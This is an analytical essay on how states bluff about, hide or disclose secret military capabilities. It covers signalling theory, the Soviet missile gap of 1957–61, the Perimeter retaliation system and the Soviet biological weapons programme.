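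Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that even a private threat can be informative, because states know that it's dangerous to change how others see their intentions. A state that threatens anyway is probably fairly determined. In *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, he also describes Anne Sartori's argument that states avoid empty threats to protect their reputation for later bargaining. Both arguments are about intentions, and they probably apply less well to secret capabilities. Everyone can see when a state threatens to attack and then doesn't, but if it falsely claims to have an AI system and no war comes, its rivals may never find out, in which case its reputation won't suffer.

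### Why proof doesn't always drive out the bluffers

The simplest answer to a boast is to ask for proof. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the unravelling argument. They wrote mainly about sellers who know the quality of their goods, but the reasoning also applies to states.

Suppose four states have military AI that would score 90, 60, 30 and 0 on a test that everyone trusts. If all four keep quiet, a rival assumes that each has the average score, 45. The states with 90 and 60 would do better to publish their results. The rival then assumes that the two silent states average 15, so the state with 30 publishes as well. Only the state with 0 stays silent, and the rival can infer its score from that. Claiming a capability without a test result wouldn't help either, since the rival would ask why the state hadn't taken the test.

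A Union officer used much the same reasoning during the American Civil War. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, describes how Confederate forces repeatedly demanded the surrender of the garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky, in September 1862. Its commander, John Wilder, had heard such boasts before and beaten off an attack. He told the Confederate general Simon Buckner that if the army outside was really so strong, there was no reason he couldn't see it. Buckner let him ride along the lines and count the artillery, and Wilder surrendered. Buckner lost almost nothing by proving his strength, because an army of about 24,000 was just as dangerous after Wilder had seen it.

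A clandestine capability is different, because proving it exists may destroy it. In the jammer example from the last section, the ministry stood to lose more than it gained by full disclosure, so it was better off claiming the jammer without proof, or saying nothing. A bluffer can give the same excuse as the real owner, that the jammer would stop working if anyone saw how it worked. The rival can therefore no longer assume that an honest ministry would have shown the jammer.

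The bluffing calculation shows how much capable states that withhold proof help bluffers. Suppose that 20 of the 30 states with the radar-blinding system have a version that would still work after disclosure. Those 20 give proof, and the other ten make bare claims. The rival will now believe a bare claim only if no more than ten of the 70 incapable states, or about 14%, are bluffing. If none of the 30 can give proof without losing the capability, the limit goes back up to 43%. If all of them can, the rival has no reason to believe a bare claim. So the capabilities that are easiest to counter are also the easiest to lie about, provided the rival finds them plausible. This adds a drawback to the choice that Green and Long describe, because a state that hides a fragile capability also makes it harder for its rivals to dismiss other states' false claims.

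Partial disclosure removes some of this cover. If states that have the capability can safely show that it blinds the radars without revealing how, a rival can expect a demonstration and doubt any state that doesn't provide one. A bluffer then has to stage a demonstration, which is harder than issuing a statement and easier to get wrong.

Fearon's example of a state that couldn't safely prove its strength is Japan before its 1904 war with Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were even, provided Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian weaknesses in the region, and it knew how far its own army had improved. Fearon argues that Japan would have accepted a compromise if it could have corrected the Russian estimate. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of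 its forces, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. Russian leaders also held the Japanese army in such contempt that they might have dismissed even good evidence.

In 1995 Fearon wrote that nobody had yet worked out the theory of this second motive, hiding strength to keep a military advantage. Lindsey later supplied a version. In his model, one state knows how good its alternative plan of attack is, and the other must choose a defence without knowing. The first state can freely reveal the truth and be believed. Even so, both strong and weak states may keep quiet, because an uninformed defender may prepare for the wrong attack. In 1943 the Allies could not realistically invade Greece, but they gained by making Germany think they might, because Germany moved forces away from Sicily.

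Lindsey's result implies that a rival cannot tell a weak state from a strong one by its silence or its willingness to fight, because both kinds hide their capabilities and both sometimes fight. War can also begin because a state overestimated its opponent and spread its defences too thin. The result depends on surprise, because if the defender's choice of plan made no difference to the outcome, strong states would show their strength and unravelling would start again.

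### Leaving the rival in doubt

A state that can't prove a claim, or doesn't want to make one, may get some deterrence just from leaving rivals unsure what it has. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may or may not have built advanced weapons and a big power that is deciding whether to attack it. Some big powers always attack and some never do. The important type is the opportunist, which attacks a small power it knows is unarmed but usually leaves an armed one alone. The small power can admit inspectors, who cost little and never make mistakes.

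The unravelling argument implies that an armed state should invite inspectors in. It may not do so if, as Baliga and Sjöström assume, there is a small chance that the small power's leader is reckless and might, for example, share the weapons with terrorists. If the big power takes a display of weapons as a sign of such a leader, it may attack.

In an example with invented numbers, an opportunist would gain 4 by attacking, but it would lose an extra 10 in the war if the small power is armed. It would lose 30 by leaving weapons with a reckless leader and nothing by leaving them with an ordinary one. It thinks there is a 5% chance that the leader is reckless.

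- If it knows that the small power is unarmed, it attacks, because it gains 4.
- If it knows that the small power is armed and still thinks the risk of a reckless leader is 5%, it holds back. Attacking would cost it 6, and waiting has an expected cost of only 1.5.
- If the display convinces it that the leader is reckless, it attacks, because 6 is a smaller loss than 30.
- If it has no information about the weapons, it holds back whenever it thinks there is more than a 47% chance that they exist.

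An opportunist that would gain only 1 from attacking does not attack if the chance is above 12%, so a fairly small doubt can deter a rival that isn't very eager to fight.

Baliga and Sjöström find that doubt can benefit both sides. A small power has a strong reason to arm if it can't hide its weakness, but may not bother if doubt protects it. The big power then faces fewer real weapons. However, it will sometimes attack a state that turns out to be armed, which can make ambiguity bad for the small power even when the big power gains. Baliga and Sjöström mention Saddam Hussein's Iraq as a state that seems to have practised such ambiguity.

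In the model, ambiguity can last but doesn't have to, because there is always another stable outcome in which the small power reveals everything. In that outcome, the big power treats silence as weakness and doesn't treat a display of weapons as reckless. Ambiguity can last only if the big power is sufficiently afraid of reckless leaders. If the harm to it from weapons in such a leader's hands were 5 instead of 30, it would leave even a reckless leader alone, so every armed state could safely invite the inspectors and only full disclosure would be stable.

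A state with two enemies may have a different reason to stay ambiguous. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a state with one enemy that would attack if the state looked weak and another that would strike first if it seemed to be growing strong. In this model, silence can be the best choice, depending on how hawkish the enemies are and how good their intelligence is.

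### Pretending to be weaker

In the autumn of 1950 China warned the United States against advancing into North Korea. American officials looked for the preparations that a serious threat would require and found few. In late November they estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese troops were in the country. There were more than 300,000, who had marched over mountain roads under orders to stay still if an aircraft appeared. Their counter-attack broke the American-led offensive. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, asks why China hid the forces that might have made its warning believable.

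He argues that a strong state has conflicting aims. It wants its rival to think it strong during bargaining, so that the rival concedes more, but if bargaining fails, it wants the rival to have thought it weak and prepared badly. In his model, a state makes a demand, and the rival can accept it or fight. A rival that fights can also pay to mobilise extra forces, which is worthwhile only against a strong opponent.

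A strong state can bluff in reverse by making the same modest demand as a weak one, so that its rival doesn't mobilise. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each side and mobilising costs the rival 10. Mobilising lowers a strong state's chance of winning from 90% to 65%, and a weak state's from 20% to 15%, so it is worth 25 to the rival against a strong state and 5 against a weak one. The rival therefore gains by mobilising if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the state is strong. Suppose it initially puts that chance at 30%. If every strong state made the modest demand, the rival's estimate would stay at 30% and it would mobilise. If only 78% of strong states do so, a modest demand lowers the estimate to 25% and the rival doesn't mobilise. The other strong states make a large demand and accept that the rival will mobilise.

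A strong state in this example would rather the rival rejected its modest demand, because it would gain more from fighting an unprepared rival than from having the demand met. Slantchev's 2009 manuscript shows that a larger advantage from surprise can lead fewer strong states to feign weakness. If the rival's mobilising cut the strong state's chance of winning to 55% instead of 65%, the rival would have more to lose by being unprepared, and would mobilise even if it saw only a 17% chance that the state was strong. The share of strong states that could safely feign weakness would then fall from 78% to 47%.

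A state has no reason to feign weakness if mobilising is so easy that its rival always does it, or so burdensome that its rival never does. Lindsey adds that a strong state also has no reason to feign weakness if it can convincingly prove its strength, without any loss, when it makes its demand, because the rival will then accept a large demand outright. China would have put its troops at risk by revealing them, since American aircraft could have bombed them. The case still doesn't confirm the model, because Slantchev has to assume that China preferred deterrence to war, and some historians think that it wanted to fight.

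A state's claims may mislead an intelligence service, because a state with nothing may exaggerate, as in the bluffing calculation, and a state with a great deal may understate what it has, as in Slantchev's model. Slantchev suggests that democracies may be at a disadvantage here, because they find it harder to hide their resolve.

### Why states keep arming in secret

Fearon, Baliga and Sjöström, and Slantchev all begin with a state that already knows something its rival doesn't. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) ask where that private information comes from. In their models, two states start with the same information, decide how much to invest in their militaries, and then bargain. If bargaining fails, they fight, and the result depends on these investments. Meirowitz and Sartori find that states have reason to keep each other uncertain about their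 investments, even though this creates a risk of war.

In simplified form, the reasoning is that no predictable level of arms is stable. If a rival could predict exactly how much a state had armed, the two would settle peacefully on terms that reflected the state's strength. But the state could then secretly build less than the rival expected, save the money and get the same terms. The rival would see this coming and offer less, which would give the state a reason to build more than expected. Each side therefore makes itself unpredictable, and sometimes one demands more than the other will accept.

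*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that the political scientist Andrew Kydd found that states tend to arm in private when their rivals think they are weak. This gives rivals another reason to doubt that a state is as weak as it appears.

Meirowitz and Sartori's result no longer holds if states can show each other exactly what they have. Lindsey reports that Meirowitz and Sartori found a peaceful outcome when they allowed such disclosure in their model. The weapons in their model still work after the other side has seen them, but a state whose best weapon is an unpatched flaw in its rival's software would have to give up that weapon to disclose it.

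## Did Soviet missile claims deter the United States?

Between 1957 and 1961 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, claimed that his factories were mass-producing intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry nuclear warheads to the United States. Many Americans came to believe that their country was falling dangerously behind and called the supposed shortfall the "missile gap". In fact the United States was ahead, and in mid-1961 the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers.

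Soviet missile claims are a good case for studying exaggeration because the US government has released its analysts' estimates from the time. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, brings together two histories of those estimates, one by the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter and one by the journalist Fred Kaplan. But several groups of Americans also had reasons to overstate Soviet strength, so the fact that Khrushchev boasted and Americans were afraid doesn't prove that his boasts caused the fear.

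### The bomber gap

The Americans had already made a similar mistake about bombers. On 13 July 1955, at an air show near Moscow, American attachés counted 28 Bisons, new Soviet bombers that might be able to reach the United States. US Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many as they flew. It also estimated how many Bisons the Fili plant in Moscow could produce, based on the plant's floor space and how quickly American aircraft makers speed up with practice, and assumed that a second plant would follow. In their joint National Intelligence Estimate of 1956, the American agencies predicted that within four or five years the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to attack the United States.

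Accounts differ on whether the Soviets faked the air show. The historian Tim Naftali says in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that they flew the same planes past repeatedly. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* records that people later blamed the bomber gap on a deception at the show. Kaplan calls the repeated fly-past an unconfirmed theory. The Air Force could have overestimated the Soviet bomber fleet even if all 28 planes were different, because the Soviets may have been flying every Bison they owned.

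CIA economists found the error by reading the bombers' tail numbers in photographs. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the plant built Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, and so was producing about half as many as the estimate implied. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small.

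The argument ended in late 1957, when the Soviets showed they could build long-range rockets. The agencies dropped the bomber forecast and predicted 500 missiles instead. According to Kaplan, the Air Force essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number. American targeting studies had suggested that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers for the kind of attack analysts thought they were planning. The most alarming number in the missile gap therefore came from an American guess about Soviet aims, and analysts were already using it before Khrushchev had an ICBM to boast about.

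### One real rocket and a series of boasts

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet government announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). TASS's *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test* (1957), which *Pravda* printed the next day, presented the test as part of a scientific research plan. *Russia tests an intercontinental ballistic missile* (2009) quotes the announcement as claiming that the missile could reach "any part of the world". American analysts had good reason to believe that the test had taken place. Three weeks before the announcement, a U-2, an American spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, had photographed the test range from a distance, and another flew directly over the range two days after the announcement. On 4 October the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

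Soviet claims about the missile became bolder over the next three years:

- **November 1957.** In an interview with the American correspondent Henry Shapiro, Khrushchev said that Soviet ballistic missiles "cannot be stopped" and proposed a "peaceful rocket contest", as Time's *Shooting Match* reported.
- **18 November 1957.** A Soviet official named Usachev told an American diplomat privately that Moscow already had enough ICBMs to destroy the United States, and that 50 to 100 "are enough". CIA (1959) kept a record of the remark.
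- **29 December 1958.** *Pravda* described the ICBM as invulnerable, according to Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Recent Soviet Propaganda Claims of ICBM Invulnerability* (1959), a report by the American agency that monitored foreign media.
- **27 January 1959.** Khrushchev told a Communist Party congress that "serial production of intercontinental ballistic rockets has been organised".
- **5 February 1959.** He said "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles", and added that this was not a threat.
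- **October 1960.** He told the United Nations that rockets were now being delivered "like sausages that come out of an automatic machine".

Khrushchev made the last and most famous of these claims in 1960, three years after Sputnik, though writers often give the wrong impression of the date. Greg Thielmann, a former US diplomat and Senate intelligence staff member, places it loosely after Sputnik in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Time's *The Thunderer Departs* reports the remark from a speech to the General Assembly in the week Khrushchev flew home from New York, and Russian Life's *Khrushchev at the UN* (2010) puts him there on 12 October 1960. He may have used the comparison before, but by then Americans had been arguing about the missile gap for years. He also said "rockets", which could include the shorter-range missiles that threatened Europe.

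Some of the Soviet claims were true. The ICBM existed, and nobody could stop one once launched. But Khrushchev exaggerated how many there were and how soon they would be ready. The first Soviet ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, weighed about 500,000 pounds and needed enormous support facilities. Its fuel had to be kept so cold that crews couldn't store it in the missile for long. It was an excellent rocket for launching satellites but a poor weapon, and the Soviets deployed very few.

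Sputnik was therefore strong evidence that Soviet engineers could build a large rocket, but little evidence of how many missiles were ready to fire. Khrushchev encouraged people to treat it as evidence of both. The Press' *Production Of Rockets* (1959) reported that when he claimed scientific leadership for his country in his January speech, he mentioned ICBM production and listed the Sputniks and a rocket launched that month. His offer of a shooting match worked in the same way, because the Soviets could have won with a handful of good missiles without revealing how many they had.

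Khrushchev also had little reason to worry that anyone would check his claims. Foreigners couldn't travel in most of the Soviet Union, and Gene Poteat, a retired CIA officer, said at the JFK Library that the agency had no case officers there at the time. The Americans couldn't treat Soviet secrecy as a sign of bluffing, because a government with hundreds of real missiles would also have hidden them, since an enemy could bomb any site it could find. In memoirs excerpted in Time, Khrushchev describes looking for ways to conceal missile sites and suggesting underground shafts to his engineers.

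### What the Americans predicted

On 12 November 1957 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or by the end of 1961 with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 24 Atlas missiles ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. Officials worried less about being outnumbered than about a Soviet strike on the bases of Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force. They thought that about 100 missiles would be enough to destroy most of the bases before the bombers could take off.

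Doubts grew because the Soviets were testing so few missiles. By August 1958 the CIA had detected only six ICBM tests. Engineers at Convair, which made the Atlas, expected to test a missile at least 20 times before calling it ready. A panel of outside experts had expected the Soviet total to reach 30 to 40 by mid-1959, but when the panel met in August 1959 the total was 25. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate", not a crash effort.

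The agencies kept to their forecast in 1958. The estimates they approved in February 1960 were lower, but still far too high. The table compares these estimates with the number of Soviet launchers that later analysis showed had existed, and with the number of American missiles planned in 1957.

| Date | Joint estimate of Soviet missiles on launchers | Air Force estimate | Actual Soviet launchers | US Atlas missiles planned |
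|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 | 24 (by 1960) |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 | 65 (by 1961) |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 | – |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 | – |

The joint estimate was at least 35 times too high for mid-1961 and four or five times too high for mid-1963. The Air Force's estimate for mid-1963 was seven times too high.

Historians give slightly different figures for the real Soviet force. Kaplan and Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, both count four ICBMs. According to the Arms Control Association article, the first went on duty in January 1960 and only two had been deployed by the end of that year. Some sources may count launchers and others the missiles on duty at them, but the Soviets weren't ahead on either count. The first Atlas became operational in September 1959, and Thielmann says the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet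 Union during the supposed gap.

Thielmann points out that the comparison was also unfair, because it set the missiles the Soviets could build against those the United States planned to build. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the defense secretary, told Congress that the estimates would now show what the Soviets probably would do. Some senators suspected a trick, because a year earlier Gates's predecessor had said the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States, and now Gates was saying there was no gap. On 29 January senators questioned Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, for most of the day about why the basis for the estimates had changed.

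By August 1960 the agencies had stopped trying to agree. The CIA predicted in that month's estimate that the Soviets would have 400 ICBMs by mid-1963, while the Air Force predicted 700 and the Army and Navy 200. The estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes.

### How photographs settled the argument

The analysts now had to show that the missiles didn't exist. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 places where the Soviets might have put ICBMs. It confirmed ICBMs at only one, the test range. The Air Force replied that U-2s had photographed only part of the Soviet Union and that the missiles could be in the rest. Two generals at Strategic Air Command said in briefings that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

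CIA analysts had an argument against a large hidden missile force that didn't depend on finding every site. American contractors told them how much work it took to deploy missiles, and one analyst, Roland Inlow, calculated that a force of the predicted size would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who would have been hard to hide. But even the sceptics assumed that a large programme existed. In April 1960 the CIA could not identify a factory producing ICBMs in quantity, but concluded from the steady supply of missiles to the test range that there must be at least one (CIA 1960).

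Politics also slowed the search. President Eisenhower had stopped U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months, partly because of Soviet protests and hopes for an arms agreement. The flights ended permanently after the Soviets shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960. It was on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, including Plesetsk in the north, where the Soviets were in fact deploying ICBMs.

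Satellites called Corona replaced the U-2. The first fully successful mission, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. As later missions covered more of the country, analysts crossed suspected sites off the list. In spring 1961 the CIA also heard from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who was spying for the Americans and the British. He said the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev cared more about appearing to have a huge ICBM force than about having one. But he warned that the Soviets would eventually build many missiles.

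The agencies were slow to accept this. In June 1961 their joint estimate was still 50 to 100 Soviet launchers, though the Army and Navy estimated "a few" and the Air Force at least 120. On 21 September, after studying the summer's satellite photographs, the agencies cut the joint estimate to between 10 and 25, which was still more than twice the number later analysts counted. The Air Force continued to expect a much faster build-up.

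### Washington answers the boast

The Kennedy administration now had to decide whether to tell the Soviets what it knew. Its first disclosure had been accidental. Early in 1961 Robert McNamara, the new defense secretary, told reporters informally what he had found out about the missile gap. His deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, later told WGBH that this embarrassed the White House, since Kennedy had made the gap a campaign issue.

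On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric sent a deliberate message in a speech to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia. He said that the United States had 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons, according to excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength*. He also said that even after a surprise attack, it could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could use in a first strike. The Iron Curtain, he said, was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to believe "the Kremlin boasts", according to a press report reposted in Realtime1960s' *Kennedy spokesman*.

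This was selective disclosure in Green and Long's sense. Gilpatric let the Soviets know that Washington knew their claims were false, but not that it had learned this from satellites. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986), he said that the speech was meant to convince the Soviets that the administration would meet any threat to Berlin, and to get its European allies to strengthen their conventional forces. Kennedy read the speech in advance, and his national security adviser wrote parts of it. Malinovsky, the Soviet defence minister, responded by accusing the United States of preparing a surprise nuclear attack.

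### How much of the gap was Khrushchev's doing?

*Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965), a study for the RAND Corporation, treated the Soviet claims as a deliberate attempt to deceive the West. It compared what Soviet leaders threatened to do with what they could do. CIA analysts similarly argued that Moscow used deceptive claims to make up for its decision not to rush the building of long-range bombers and ICBMs.

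Mihalka cautions in *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* that Western writers had very little direct evidence of Soviet aims and had to infer them from what the Soviets said, did and built. Later evidence supports the inference. When Khrushchev's son asked him why he was exaggerating, Khrushchev answered that "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power," according to Thielmann. Naftali, drawing on Soviet records, says that in late 1959 Khrushchev decided to cut conventional forces and rely on missiles that would take years to develop. Khrushchev knew this would leave the Soviet Union behind, and he feared the Americans would take advantage.

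Khrushchev also made more modest claims in private. According to CIA analysts, he told an American visitor in autumn 1958 that the Soviets had kept up and were ahead "in some ways". Another American who spoke to him that month thought he didn't believe either side had broken the stalemate.

The case for deliberate deception is strong, but it's much harder to say how far the deception caused Americans to believe in a missile gap. The best evidence that American analysts took Khrushchev seriously comes from 1959. After his boasts that winter, the United States Intelligence Board, which represented the intelligence agencies, ordered a new assessment for Dulles, and two CIA papers accepted as fact that the Soviets had begun mass production. If analysts who were trying to be sceptical believed this, the public probably did too.

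But Khrushchev can't have been the source of the first estimate, because the agencies forecast 500 missiles in November 1957, before his main production claims. Kaplan puts the peak of the gap in the 1958 estimate, and the numbers began to fall in 1959, just as the claims became bolder. Between November 1957 and September 1961, the official figure for 1961 fell from as many as 500 to between 140 and 200, then to between 50 and 100, and finally to between 10 and 25. The estimates might have fallen faster if he had kept quiet, since his claims gave analysts a reason to assume that they were missing something. The bomber gap also suggests that high estimates didn't depend on his claims, because the Americans reached the same figure of 500 from an air show and assumptions about a factory, without any claims about missiles.

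Several groups of Americans also gained from high estimates. Thielmann argues that the people who assess a foreign threat often belong to organisations that benefit from a large one. The Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles, and a large Soviet force helped to justify them. Thomas Lanphier, a former aide to Senator Stuart Symington, worked for Convair, which stood to sell more Atlas missiles if the Soviet missile force was large. In 1958 he told Symington and Dulles that the Soviets had tested far more ICBMs than the CIA was reporting. A committee under an Air Force colonel investigated the claim, found no evidence for it, and suspected that Lanphier's sources were counting tests of shorter-range missiles.

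Symington, a Democrat preparing to run for president, used the missile gap against Eisenhower, a Republican, and so did Kennedy. According to Day, Dulles briefed Kennedy on Soviet missiles on 23 July 1960, so Kennedy had heard the intelligence when he said in October that the Soviets were going to be ahead. He may have believed this, though, because the official estimates still predicted hundreds of Soviet missiles, and Dulles had referred him to the Defense Department when he asked how the United States itself stood.

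An agency's estimate can be accurate even when the agency stands to gain from it. The Army and Navy had reason to make the Soviet threat look small because they competed with the Air Force for money, yet their estimates were the closest to the truth. The CIA's sceptics had no missile budget at stake, but they shared the general belief that the Soviets wanted to be able to destroy American nuclear forces in a first strike. Kaplan said at the JFK Library that they were afraid to suggest the Soviets had only a dozen missiles because so small a force would have contradicted this belief.

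Khrushchev probably strengthened and prolonged the American belief in a missile gap rather than creating it. A real ICBM test, Soviet secrecy and American assumptions about Soviet aims would have produced a frightening estimate without him. He added statements that the Air Force and the Democrats could quote, from the one man who certainly knew the truth. In theory, a bluff should work best in this situation, because Americans already thought a large Soviet missile force was likely, and wrongly dismissing it would have been very dangerous.

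### What the bluff won and what it cost

Khrushchev tried most clearly to use his supposed missile strength over Berlin. The United States, Britain and France kept troops in West Berlin, which was inside communist East Germany. In November 1958 he gave them six months to accept a German peace treaty on his terms. He made his boldest claims about ICBM production during those months, but all three refused, and the deadline passed without result. The crisis returned in 1961, and the East Germans built the Berlin Wall that August, but the Western troops stayed. Kennedy sent reinforcements and called up about 150,000 reservists.

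It is hard to judge whether Khrushchev's missile claims deterred an American attack. The United States did not attack, but neither Kaplan nor the CIA historians identify an attack that it planned and then gave up. Even without the boasts, the United States had reason to be cautious because the Soviets had many shorter-range missiles aimed at Western Europe, which the CIA study described as holding Europe hostage.

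The two American presidents were also hard to fool completely. Eisenhower had asked an aide what had happened to the bomber gap, and after hearing how the estimates had gone wrong, he felt able to resist the panic over missiles. Still, Naftali asks how a president without good intelligence could have safely called Khrushchev's bluff while Khrushchev was threatening Berlin. Khrushchev's claims may have made the United States somewhat more cautious in ways the records don't show. He also had some success with neutral countries. Time reported that the sausages speech alarmed most delegates at the United Nations, and expected small neutral states to press harder for disarmament "with or without foolproof controls".

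The main drawback of the Soviet claims was that the United States, believing it was behind, began to arm faster. After the Soviet successes of 1957, it started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. The Minuteman, a new ICBM, became the largest of the missile programmes. According to Gilpatric, the Air Force first wanted several thousand Minutemen, then asked for 2,000, and finally had to accept 1,000. The Soviet Union had 91 ICBM launchers in mid-1963.

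Khrushchev's claims were not the only reason the United States built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Kennedy administration kept expanding its forces after it knew that there was no missile gap. Gilpatric announced that the United States had increased its capacity to build Minutemen in the same speech in which he dismissed the Kremlin's boasts. He also said that the Air Force pushed for so many partly because it feared losing ground to the Navy, which was putting missiles on submarines. The scare probably got the programmes started and made them politically safe, while rivalry between the services helped to set their size. The United States might have built fewer missiles without Khrushchev's claims, but nobody can say how many fewer.

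Historians also disagree about whether the bluff led to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Some think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba because his real ICBM force was so small. He had only about 38 launchers that summer, and Gilpatric had said publicly that the United States was ahead. The Soviets had plenty of shorter-range missiles, which could reach American cities from Cuba. Others think he mainly wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion or to gain an advantage over Berlin. Gilpatric told WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he saw the deployment as a tactical step that would make Berlin and relations with the allies more difficult, not as a major strategic move.

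Even if the first explanation is right, the bluff may not have caused the crisis. The Soviet Union would have been short of ICBMs whether or not Khrushchev had lied about them. The lie may have changed the size of the American lead and how embarrassing it was for the Soviets when that lead was announced in public.

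## How have other states hidden, hinted at or faked secret weapons?

Khrushchev boasted of missiles he didn't have. His successors built a large biological weapons programme and a system for retaliating after a nuclear attack, and kept quiet about both. In the same period, American officials planned to fake a missile-defence success. Iraq later failed to convince the world that it had disarmed.

### Perimeter: a deterrent that Moscow didn't mention

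On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart and saw nothing remarkable. Nine years later, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) explained that the Soviets had been exercising a system, now known as Perimeter or the Dead Hand, for launching their nuclear missiles after an attack had killed their leaders or cut them off.

In Blair's account, the general staff would activate Perimeter during a crisis by sending part of the launch codes to a radio station near Moscow. A small team there had to carry out a few mechanical steps, after which automatic equipment would take over. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions nearby and a break in contact with the general staff, it would compose a launch order and send it through a buried antenna to special rockets as far as 600 miles away. These rockets would fly across the missile fields for half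 an hour, transmitting orders to fire. In the 1984 exercise, one of them relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

Nobody outside Russia can be sure how automatic Perimeter was. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, reports that interviews with former Soviet officials raise the possibility that it needed no human at all, but that some of the officials doubted it was ever fully deployed. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) says that the Soviet Union never built an automatic doomsday machine and that Perimeter, which people often mistake for one, is a communication system.

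On any of these accounts, Perimeter could have deterred especially an attack meant to prevent retaliation by killing the Soviet leadership first, because it was designed to let the Soviet Union retaliate anyway. If the East German reports about CANOPY WING are right, the United States was working on ways to disrupt Soviet nuclear command in the same years. Moscow would then have been hiding Perimeter from the American planners who most needed to know about it.

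Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on the system, thought the secrecy was "utter stupidity", according to West Hawaii Today (2012). If he was right, the secrecy may just have been habit. Russians were still wary of discussing such subjects after the Soviet collapse, and Yarynich was cautious when he gave Blair the details in the early 1990s.

Yarynich also gave a more flattering explanation. In a Wired article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, he and another insider, Zheleznyakov, said the Soviets built Perimeter to restrain themselves. A leader who is warned of incoming missiles has minutes to decide whether the alarm is real, and may fire because he fears he will soon be unable to. If he trusts Perimeter to retaliate for him, he can wait. This works even if the Americans don't know about the system. But the explanation accounts better for building Perimeter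 than for hiding it, since telling Washington would have added some deterrence without making Soviet leaders any less patient. It also relies on what two men remembered decades later.

Green and Long's theory suggests that Moscow may also have hidden Perimeter because it feared countermeasures. Unlike the machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, Perimeter depended on a radio station, an antenna and a limited number of rockets, which an enemy who knew about them could have tried to bomb or jam. This explanation is an inference from the design. Moscow could still have announced that retaliation was assured without saying where the antenna was, though Washington might have dismissed the announcement as a bluff.

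At least one senior Soviet official saw the value of telling the enemy. Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party department responsible for military industry, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system. He added in parentheses that it would come "with a notification to the adversary". The leadership didn't take up the idea of notifying the adversary.

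The secrecy is not known to have made any crisis worse. Knowledge of the system spread slowly even after it became public. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) called the Wired article "a public unveiling" sixteen years after Blair had described the system in The New York Times.

### The Soviet biological programme: a weapon Moscow had promised not to have

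The Soviet Union had a much stronger reason to hide its biological weapons. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling them. The convention had no inspectors. Over the following years the Soviet government expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also did legitimate work on vaccines and medicines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

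Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme, but they had little proof. In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory, and Western scientists disagreed for years about who was right. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. The British and American governments confronted Moscow privately, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992. In 1994 a study in *Science* by the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

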